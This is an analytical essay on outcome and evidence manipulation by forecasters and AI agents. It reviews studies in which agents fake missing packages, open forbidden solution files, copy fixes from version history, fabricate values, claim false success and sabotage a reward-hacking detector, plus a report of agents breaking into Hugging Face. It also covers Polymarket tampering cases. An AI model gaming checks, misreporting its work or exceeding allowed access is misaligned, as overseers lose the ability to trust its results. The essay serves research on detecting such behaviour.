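An honest forecast of q has an average loss of q(1 − q). *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) uses this to show that forecasters who want a good average score should avoid uncertain questions. A forecaster who can control the result can instead forecast 0 or 1 and make that forecast come true. This reduces the loss to zero, so the gain from interfering is q(1 − q). The gain is largest at q = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.0475 at q = 0.95.

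A forecaster with partial influence over an event gains most when the outcome is already fairly predictable. Raising the chance of an event from 50% to 60% reduces the average loss by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24, while raising it from 80% to 90% reduces the loss by 0.07. Unlike a bettor who holds "yes" contracts, this forecaster benefits from making either result more predictable. The forecaster also earns the same reward for falsifying the record of the event as for changing the event itself.

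People already manipulate outcomes in this way when they have money at stake. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies Polymarket contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin will rise over five minutes. It finds that bettors trade Bitcoin at the end of the period to push the price above or below where it started. In the median period, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts paying up to $1 each, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin changed hands on Binance, the largest exchange for it. A manipulator needs far less trading than that, because a burst in the last seconds is enough. The push needed is smallest when the price is close to where it started, which is also when the outcome is most uncertain.

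### Past questions and live ones

A model that trains on past questions cannot change the results, because they are already in. It can still cheat by finding the answers. When Chandak and colleagues left hints about the answers in their training questions, their model became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to rely on the hints.

Live questions remove that shortcut, since nobody has published the answer yet, but they give an agent time to affect the answer. In FutureWorld, agents make forecasts at 20:00, and the system tries to retrieve the results at 20:30 the next day. Han and colleagues trained three small models in FutureWorld for eight days on 500 questions a day, and accuracy and calibration generally improved. One sample question was whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be between 84 and 85°F. The agents could only search the web, so they had no practical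 way to affect the answer. An agent that could also send messages, publish articles or spend money might be able to.

No published experiment appears to have let a language model affect how its own real-world forecasting questions resolve and then trained it on the results. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists feedback between forecasts and outcomes as a subject for future work. *Machine Spirits* (2026) comes close with simulated markets in which six language models repeatedly forecast a price that depends on their own forecasts, and earn more for accuracy. But the models receive instructions and their recent answers as context, and are not trained on their earnings.

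A model that cannot affect outcomes during training may still behave unsafely later. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways a predictor could come to influence outcomes without any developer intending it. For example, a model trained only on historical data may generalise to seeking high scores by any means, and then operate somewhere it can detect that it is able to affect the result. A model may also learn to compare possible forecasts by the score each would bring, including the effect of announcing it.

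### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even a forecaster with no tools may be able to affect the outcomes it predicts, because people act on forecasts. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. Researchers now call forecasts that affect their own outcomes "performative".

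Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money if the forecast is alarming. If the published probability is p, the actual chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Announcing a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 makes the actual chance of a run equal to the forecast. The Brier score doesn't favor the harmless forecast of 0.1 over 0.9, since both have an average loss of 0.09. If the system instead announces that a run is certain, the actual chance rises to 94.6% and the average loss is 0.054, the lowest available. The best-scoring forecast therefore overstates the danger and very probably causes the run.

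Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast can influence the outcome, any strictly proper scoring rule will sometimes give the best score to a forecast that is not honest. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities that resulted from making it was 0.10. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed rule can make this error as small as desired if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, but the stakes have to vary enormously across the probability scale. No rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

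Another remedy is to change the training so that, at each step, the algorithm treats the probabilities produced by the last forecast as fixed and adjusts the forecast towards them. The forecaster is then not rewarded for changing the outcome, and under suitable conditions it settles on a forecast that matches the probability it produces. But in the bank example, a forecaster that starts below 0.6 settles at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 settles at 0.9. Both final forecasts are honest, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to fail.

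Sometimes no honest forecast exists, because any forecast would change the outcome and make itself wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases exceeds one half. A high forecast is wrong because distancing prevents the cases, and a low forecast is wrong because the government does nothing and many cases occur. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both can be correct whatever the government does, as long as the forecasts affect cases only through the decision on distancing.

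### Joint scoring rules

Conditional forecasts create a new opportunity for manipulation because the forecaster can influence which action people take. Suppose a doctor asks for the chance of recovery under treatments A and B and will choose the one with the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% for A and 25% for B. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the doctor chooses A, and the average Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for A and the true 25% for B, the doctor chooses B, and the average loss falls to 0.1875. The false forecast for A is never scored, because nobody observes what would have happened under A.

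Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters and paying each one its own score minus the average score of the others. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) credits a payment of this form to Kilgour and Gerchak, who used it in 2004 for ordinary forecasts. The payments always sum to zero. An action that makes the outcome easier to predict helps every forecaster equally, so none of them gains by steering the doctor towards it.

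The doctor also needs a rule for handling disagreement, and believing the most optimistic forecast for each treatment works. If one forecaster reports 20% for A while the other honestly reports 50%, the doctor still chooses A. The liar loses 0.09 on average and the honest forecaster gains 0.09. If both report 20%, the doctor chooses B and both score zero, but either could gain 0.09 on average by telling the truth about A. Exaggerating B also fails, because the doctor then chooses B and the exaggeration counts against the forecaster who made it. In equilibrium, when no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the doctor chooses A and both forecasts for A are honest. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can guarantee this.

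The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and will expose the others' lies for a higher score. Two copies of one AI system would both score zero whether they told the same lie or were both honest, so the score would not deter them from lying if they shared some other goal. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, and a pessimistic forecast can still lead the professor to order something cheap.

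Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training algorithm was designed to account for how each forecast would affect the decision. With ordinary scoring, the model learned to steer the decision towards predictable actions. Its overall accuracy rose at first and then fell, and the benefit to the decision maker stopped growing. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the benefit to the decision maker both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. The experiment shows that a model can learn to manipulate when training rewards it, but not how often this would happen in ordinary training, where the algorithm does not directly account for a forecast's effect on the decision.

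Sempere and Lawsen point out that scoring forecasters against each other also discourages them from sharing information and rewards them for spreading false information. They cite a suspicious 2017 poll that showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. A political scientist suspected that whoever made the poll did so partly to move the betting markets. The poll's publisher denied this.

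Zero-sum scoring also doesn't help against a forecaster who secretly changes the result. Suppose a rival honestly forecasts 0.9, and the manipulator prevents the event and forecasts 0. The rival's loss is 0.81 and the manipulator's is 0, so the manipulator scores 0.81. Guaranteeing the event and forecasting 1 would score only 0.01. Secret interference therefore scores highest when it produces an upset. The same reasoning applies to FutureWorld's training method, which grades four attempts at each question against one shared outcome and compares each attempt with the group's average.

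Paying forecasters so that they have no reason to take actions that harm the person asking can be expensive. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) shows that with n forecasters, such a scheme costs, in the worst case, on the order of n times as much as one without this protection.

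## Do AI agents already shape the evidence they are judged on?

A false result can pass a check in several ways. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program and is judged by whether the program passes a set of tests. The agent may write a faulty repair in good faith, and the tests may be too weak to catch the fault. It may instead copy the expected answers into the program because earlier training rewarded it for doing so, a learned shortcut that requires no idea of what the tests are for. Or it may recognise that it cannot repair the program and make the tests pass anyway, which is deliberate falsification.

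The tests pass in every case, so researchers cannot tell the cases apart from the score alone. To show that an agent learned a shortcut, they have to watch the behaviour spread during training. To show that it deliberately falsified a result, they need evidence of what it believed, such as its written reasoning or a change in its behaviour when its beliefs change. Most of the recent studies test finished models, so they can show that an agent faked a result more easily than why it did so.

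### Faking a missing package

Programs often depend on packages, which are reusable software written by other people. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, studied agents that install a program's packages and then run its tests to confirm that it works. Matter wrote small programs that needed packages the agents had no legitimate way to get, such as ones stored on a company's internal server. The tests could pass only if the agent forged the package or altered the tests.

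SetupX, a setup system running Alibaba's model Qwen3.5-Plus, faked the package in all 16 runs. Matter then added a rule to the prompt that forbade the agent from writing a replacement and required it to report that setup was impossible. The agent still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs. In one, it recalled the rule, reasoned that the test environment ought to contain the package, wrote, "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround," and created the fake in the same step.

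Matter also built a simpler agent to compare remedies. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16 for each model, in which the agent faked a package.

| Remedy | Qwen3.5-Plus | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A written policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| Policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy, reporting tool and a rule against replacement packages | 2 | 0 |
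| A direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule, reporting tool and an automatic stop after a report | 0 | 0 |

A right of appeal alone does not stop agents from cheating. Neither model used the reporting tool when it came without a policy or rule. With the direct rule alone, Qwen faked a package in only 3 of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until it reached the 60-step limit. Qwen needed both a rule that named the forbidden behaviour and a clear way to stop. Matter cites more encouraging results by Gomez, who tested eight models on coding tasks and found that a policy combined with a reporting tool cut cheating from 23.6% to 5.3%.

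How well the best remedy worked also depended on the surrounding system. In Repo2Run, another setup system, agents still faked packages in at least 13 of 16 runs after Matter added the remedy. They stopped only when Matter also replaced the system's prompt and removed a reminder, repeated after every step, to pass the tests.

The fakes that agents made when no rule prohibited them are hard to classify, because the instructions asked for passing tests and programmers often write stand-in packages for testing. An agent that cites a rule against stand-ins and then writes one is closer to deliberate falsification. Matter cautions that the logs show what the agents wrote before acting, which may not be why they acted. Some of the checks were also weak. Repo2Run's own check confirms only that the tests can be found and loaded, so even an honest agent could pass it with a program that doesn't work.

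### Answers within reach

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested prohibitions against a different shortcut. They put the reference solution and grading tests in a folder inside each of 89 programming tasks and used software to record every access to these files. Five models attempted each task at each of five warning levels, for 2,225 runs.

With no warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs. A general request to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, a warning about an information leak reduced it to 5.7%, and an instruction not to open solutions or tests reduced it to zero. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the general request (59.8% of runs) than with no warning (47.7%), and it still opened them in 16.3% of runs when the prompt named the folder and forbade reading it. The general request is the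 most realistic condition, because designers can forbid by name only the tricks they have thought of.

The agents also behaved differently after opening the files. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 disclosed in one final report that it had read the reference solution, and offered to redo the task without it. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, ran the forbidden files in one task and then noted that the rule covered only reading them. Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, as the simple model of work and falsification predicts if the downside of cheating is about the same on every task.

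None of these rates measures a general tendency to cheat. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in one, where the tests contradicted the instructions, and on at most 2% in the other.

### Unearned passes on benchmarks

Public benchmarks sometimes contain their own answers by accident. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the agent did not demonstrate the ability the task was meant to test. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if the record shows a specific trick, indicates that the agent chose it knowingly, and connects it to the grade. Language models judged the runs by these criteria. To check the models' verdicts, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs.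 The two agreed on 31, and the models gave the same verdict on all 31.

The largest differences appeared on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Violations | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 2% |
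| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4% |

The most common trick was to search the program's version history, which in these tasks also contained the official fix. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol both had many unearned passes. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's were violations, while nearly all of GPT-5.1 Codex's came without evidence of deliberate exploitation. That suggests GPT-5.1 Codex mostly benefited from weak checks, though some exploitation may have gone undetected.

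In one task on another benchmark, the agent had to add tests to an existing file. It wrote seven working tests in a new file instead, and the checker accepted them, which shows that the check was weak. In another task, the user had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer. The agent invented a constant that made its calculation produce those six characters, which is good evidence of deliberate falsification.

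Copying an official repair is harder to classify, because the program works afterwards. Whether the copying is honest work or falsification depends on what the evidence is meant to show. It can be honest work if the owner only wants a working program, but on a benchmark meant to measure skill, it produces false evidence.

The newest models may have low violation rates because they had fewer chances to cheat, not because they behave better. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to version histories and the internet. A model that stops cheating may also fail the task, which removes that attempt from the comparison. This second effect is small here, since Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

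Removing the answers was harder than expected. In one task, a repair deleted the official solution from the version history but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere. The repair looked complete because the old trick no longer worked, but the agent found the copy in one of seven new attempts.

### Copied, confessed and fabricated answers

An agent can also give a correct answer that has no traceable source. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) traced the answers of five models on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The researchers checked whether each value that matched the reference answer appeared in the output of a command, in material the agent had read, or only in text the agent had typed. If the task required a calculation and the run contained no trace of one, they could mark the result as gamed.

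The gamed results were sorted by the evidence against them. "Copied" means the agent reproduced a value from the prompt that it should have calculated. "Confessed" means the value had no traceable source and the agent admitted to copying or inventing it. "Fabricated" means the value had no visible source and a language model judged against the agent in at least two of three votes.

| Model | Copied | Confessed | Fabricated | Gamed results out of 97 tasks |
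|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1 | 1 | 23 | 25 |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 | 4 | 0 | 34 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 2 | 44 | 49 |

Fabrication accounts for 122 of the 136 gamed results, but the evidence for it is the weakest. A model that remembered the answer, or worked it out without running any code, could also leave no traceable calculation. Sediqin and colleagues checked all 63 gamed results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol by hand and upheld every one. But they state that the label means no calculation could be traced, and does not establish that the model intended to cheat. The four confessions are better evidence of deliberate falsification. In one, Sonnet 4.6 admitted that it could not run the required software and had built results by hand to resemble the software's output.

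Most of these agents gained little from gaming, since only 23 of the 136 gamed results came from passing runs. The share of passing runs that were gamed ranged from 1 of 22 for Opus 5 to 10 of 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The audit also misses some fakes. Sediqin and colleagues inserted the correct answer into runs they had cleared. Their method flagged 36 of 38 runs in which the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 in which a script had written it. An agent can therefore escape detection by having a script print the invented number.

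The agents' own reports were unreliable too. Opus 5 falsely claimed success on 17 of the 97 tasks and Sonnet 4.6 on 55. These counts don't show whether the agents lied or misjudged their own work.

### Shortcuts that develop in training

Researchers have to control the training to see a shortcut develop. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents from scratch in a grid world where they had to find a key and open a door. These agents were not language models and produced no written reasoning.

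Besides the reward for finishing, the agents earned a bonus for four signs of progress: seeing a new view, picking something up, putting it down, and opening or closing a door. Each sign k had a "need", h_k, that started at 0.5 and fell when the event happened. The bonus at each step was the fall in

V = Σ w_k·h_k²,

where the weights w_k came from a computer search for a bonus that helped agents learn. Metoyer then added a free action that reset all four needs to zero. The reset produced the sign of progress without any progress. The weights sum to about 2.56, so an agent that pressed it at the start immediately earned 2.56 × 0.5² = 0.64, the largest total bonus available in an episode.

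Metoyer trained 20 agents with the reset and 20 without it, each from a different random starting point. The mean success rate over the whole of training was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. Agents with no bonus had scored 0.286 in a separate batch, so a bonus that agents could trigger themselves appears to have been worse than none.

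Judging by the formula, this probably happens because the reset removes the reward that would have guided the agent to the key. Normally, picking up the key reduces one need from 0.5 to zero and gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.5², or about 0.16. After a reset, that need is already zero and never grows back, so picking up the key gives no reward.

The agents pressed the reset more often than chance early in training, but by the end they pressed it on only 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions. Their behaviour remained close to random, yet they still collected almost the full bonus. They had learned a shortcut that also kept them from learning the task, and nothing in the experiment suggests deliberate falsification.

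Language models learn shortcuts in training too. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Under their first two reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and when they included harmless models so that the auditor lost reward for false alarms. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, including one that allowed reward tampering and one in which the model evaluated itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. In these cases the models clearly learned the shortcuts in training, but that does not establish whether they recognised their output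 as false.

### Learning to follow the grader

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on the answer. For example, a model might decide not to fake a test because a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward without hacking it, but it might fake the test if it expected to succeed.

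In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency by changing what models believed about their grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. In the main test, each copy had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

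| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version sided with its supposed grader much more consistently. The two copies differed only in the documents they had read, so comparing them gives better evidence about motives than written reasoning alone. But breaking a promise does not forge evidence, so the experiment shows only a disposition that could lead to deliberate falsification.

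Later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless questions of coding style, on average across 14 sets of tasks, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. When the documents described conflicts between users and developers or other authorities, rather than a grader, training changed the results comparatively little. In another test, Højmark and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the supposed grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

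The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show what produces reward-seeking.

One possible explanation is the variety of the training tasks, since *Physics of RL* predicts that more varied training favours reward-seeking. In its toy model, reward-seeking could start out much rarer and still dominate if training was varied enough. Højmark and colleagues' results are consistent with this prediction but don't test it, because they followed a single training run and did not change how varied its tasks were. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues,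 sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help test such predictions.

Developers often add new training tasks to remove a shortcut that works only on the old ones. If more varied training does favour reward-seeking, this could backfire. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader gets as much reward as a model that aims to do the job. Training on the new tasks would then not favour the second model.

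In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test calculated scores, rather than to steal the answer keys. This finding suggests that the agents deliberately sought reward, but not that they falsified results.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

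Learning to cheat on tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from the company's production training that were vulnerable to those tricks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims.

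When the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. The model had learned to cheat on tests as a shortcut because training rewarded it. Sabotaging the detector was closer to deliberate falsification, because a weakened detector would miss reward hacking and so produce false evidence of good behaviour.

After ordinary safety training on chat-style questions, the model behaved well in chats but continued to misbehave when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. One explanation is that the model no longer learned to associate earning reward with breaking rules. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial remedy, and cite later work in which the training still generalised badly. The experiment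 also began with a model that already knew how to cheat, so it shows what learning to cheat can lead to, but not how often ordinary training would have the same result.

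## What happens when a single source settles the question?

The simplest way to resolve a question is to name one source in advance and pay according to what it shows. Anyone can check the result, and the judge has little to decide. But whoever can change that record also controls the payment. In 2025 and 2026, bettors on Polymarket stood to gain from changes to a thermometer, a war map, a news report and the price of Bitcoin. In some of these cases, nobody has publicly established who changed the record or how, whereas researchers who test AI agents can read logs of what the agents did.

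### A thermometer at a Paris airport

Polymarket takes bets on each day's highest temperature in Paris. In early April 2026, it settled them using readings from one automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport, run by the French weather service, Météo-France. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature there jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, each time setting the day's high. On the second evening, the reading had fallen from 18.8°C in the late afternoon to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Recorded humidity fell sharply at about the same time.

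No other station in the area showed the jump, according to an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps cited in NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The true high at the airport on 15 April was therefore probably 18.8°C, and bets on 18°C should have won. Instead, a trader who had staked $119 against 18°C, 20 times their usual bet, made a profit of $21,398. A contract that paid $1 had therefore cost about half a cent, so other traders must have considered 18°C almost certain. On 6 April, another account won nearly $14,000 with a bet of $735, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. Bettors put about $1.4 million into the two days' contracts, more than twice the usual volume.

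Météo-France filed a police complaint alleging that someone had tampered with an automated data system. It cited the sensor data and unspecified "physical findings" on one of its instruments. The popular story that someone used a hair dryer began as a guess on weather and betting forums, where others suggested a lighter. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that a portable heat source held near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough. That makes the method plausible and cheap, but it isn't evidence that anyone used it.

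The betting rule made the station easier to exploit because it used the daily maximum, which depends on a single reading. A few minutes of falsely high readings can therefore decide the day's result. By contrast, a thermometer that reads 5°C too high for 12 minutes raises the day's average by only about 0.04°C.

*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, noticed the first spike the same evening. Polymarket was still using the station nine days later. On 19 April it switched to a station at another airport, Le Bourget, so the bets still depended on one thermometer. Checking the reading against neighbouring stations would have been a better safeguard. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) found no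 indication that Polymarket had made anyone return their winnings.

The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to the national cybercrime office. The latest official account is *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a 17 July statement by the French gambling regulator, ANJ. It names no suspect and says only that weather sensors "may have been hacked". On 16 July, ANJ had ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's website on the ground that it promoted illegal gambling. Polymarket was contesting the ban in August, according to Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026).

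### An edit to a war map

Polymarket settles many bets on the war in Ukraine from an online map published by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute admits that someone made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to the map on the night of 15–16 November 2025, Eastern time. It says the edit was gone before the next day's normal work began and did not affect its assessments. The statement does not identify who made the edit, why they made it or which part of the map it changed, and it does not mention betting.

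404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* connects the edit to a bet on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by mid-November. A Russian advance appeared on the map, the bet resolved, and the advance disappeared. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* adds that the false advance covered a key intersection. Bettors had put $1.3 million into the market, and those who backed a Russian capture could make returns of up to 33,000%, or $33,000 on a $100 stake. Ukrainian troops were still fighting for Myrnohrad when the article appeared, so Polymarket had paid out on a capture that had not happened.

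The evidence that someone made the edit for money is circumstantial. On 18 November, the institute removed a geospatial researcher's name from its maps and website, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the researcher. The institute did not confirm the firing or an internal investigation. This does not prove that the researcher made the edit, placed a bet or took a bribe. Bettors also point out that in October, just before another market resolved, the institute's map showed a railway in the city of Kupiansk under Russian control, while rival maps did not. But front lines are hard to locate, and honest mapmakers often disagree about them.

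The published times also conflict. 404 Media puts the false advance just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington. The institute dates its unauthorised edit to the following night. The accounts would agree if one had the date wrong by a day, but neither source explains the difference.

The institute now posts a note on the map while its staff are making changes, and another when the day's version is final. If Polymarket waited for the second note before paying, it would settle some hours later but avoid paying on an edit that the institute removes overnight. It would still pay on a false edit that survived the institute's review. The institute told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to people using its maps to settle bets.

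### Threats against a reporter

On 10 March 2026, during Iran's missile attacks on Israel, something exploded in woodland outside Beit Shemesh, a city near Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that a missile had hit an open area and injured nobody. His article *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes the days of pressure that followed.

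Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Intercepted missiles did not count, even if their debris caused damage. "No" would also win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, according to The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). The outcome therefore depended on whether a warhead or debris caused the explosion, a detail that mattered little to most readers. Polymarket's token voters would make the final decision, but Fabian's report was strong evidence for "yes", and people who had bet on "no" wanted him to change it.

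Fabian had good reasons for his version. Footage showed an explosion far larger than debris would normally cause, and he told the Post that the Israeli military had verbally confirmed the warhead. But the military's daily report mentioned no missile strike, and a spokesperson later had nothing to add, which left a gap in the official record that the bettors were exploiting.

The bettors' first emails politely asked for a correction. Then someone circulated a forged reply in which Fabian appeared to say that the military had confirmed an interception and that he was correcting the article. The forgery could mislead traders and voters even if the article never changed. Another bettor offered one of Fabian's colleagues a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the article. Finally, someone using the name Haim sent Fabian death threats with details about his family, offered him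 money, and claimed that his report would cost the bettors $900,000.

Fabian told the Post that he considered giving in because the detail hardly mattered. He decided against it partly because he expected the bettors to make more demands once they knew pressure worked. He reported the threats to the police and published his account. Polymarket condemned the harassment, said it had banned the accounts involved and promised to give their details to the authorities.

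Bettors wagered most of the money after Fabian's report. The Post calculates that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March and that bettors wagered another $7 million during the dispute. Fabian puts the total wagered at over $14 million. Two bettors stood to win about $400,000 each from a "no", and another stood to win $1.6 million from a "yes". Bets on a report may grow many times larger after publication, so a newspaper cannot use their size at publication to decide how carefully to protect the report from pressure.

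This attempt became public because Fabian refused and wrote about it. If a reporter accepted a share of the winnings, readers would see only an ordinary correction. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often such offers succeed.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

Traders can also change what the source measures, as bettors did when they pushed the price of Bitcoin at the end of Polymarket's five-minute contracts. Until August 2026, the result depended on two readings of a Chainlink price feed, one at the start of the period and one at the end. For this feed, several data firms each calculate an average price across many exchanges, independent operators take the median of those averages, and Chainlink's network publishes the median of the operators' figures.

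A trader can manipulate the Chainlink price with a large order on one exchange, even though the price draws on many. Other traders profit from any price gap between exchanges and quickly close it, which moves the price on the rest. The price on Binance was usually within about 0.025% of the Chainlink price. Moving the price this way is outcome manipulation, because Bitcoin does briefly trade at the new price.

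*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University, looks for such pushes in Binance's trading records. The researchers measured the gap between purchases and sales in each ten-second slice of every five-minute period. After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, the gap in the final slice grew by about 50% relative to the rest of the period. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the bet was still close to even ten seconds before the end, when a push is cheapest. In those close periods, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas a price that had moved on real news would have been more likely to hold.

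The researchers then labelled 1,613 periods as manipulated, the tenth with the largest final burst of trading relative to the rest of the period. When the market in these periods gave one side at least a 90% chance and the burst went against it, the favourite lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. A late burst can therefore overturn a nearly settled bet, but a large order would sometimes do that whatever the trader's motive.

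The paper gives two reasons to doubt that the trading was innocent hedging, in which a dealer who has sold many "up" contracts buys Bitcoin to offset the risk. When one side is almost certain to win, small changes in the Bitcoin price barely affect the contract's value, so the dealer has little to hedge. And a dealer who builds up risk over five minutes would normally hedge along the way, but this trading came in one burst at the end.

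The estimate of who profited is weaker. The researchers classified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as manipulators because each had traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them. Together these accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and roughly broke even in the others, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods. But some accounts would meet these criteria by luck, and they would also tend to do no better than average in the other periods. The researchers acknowledge that they identified manipulators by their profits and did not observe their intentions.

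One of the two proposed fixes is a longer contract, which gives the price more time to move away from its starting point, so a late push can decide fewer bets. In Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts, the final burst was only about 7% above its earlier level and had no detectable effect on the price. The longer period may not explain all of that difference, because tripling it would make near-ties only about 40% rarer if prices moved at random.

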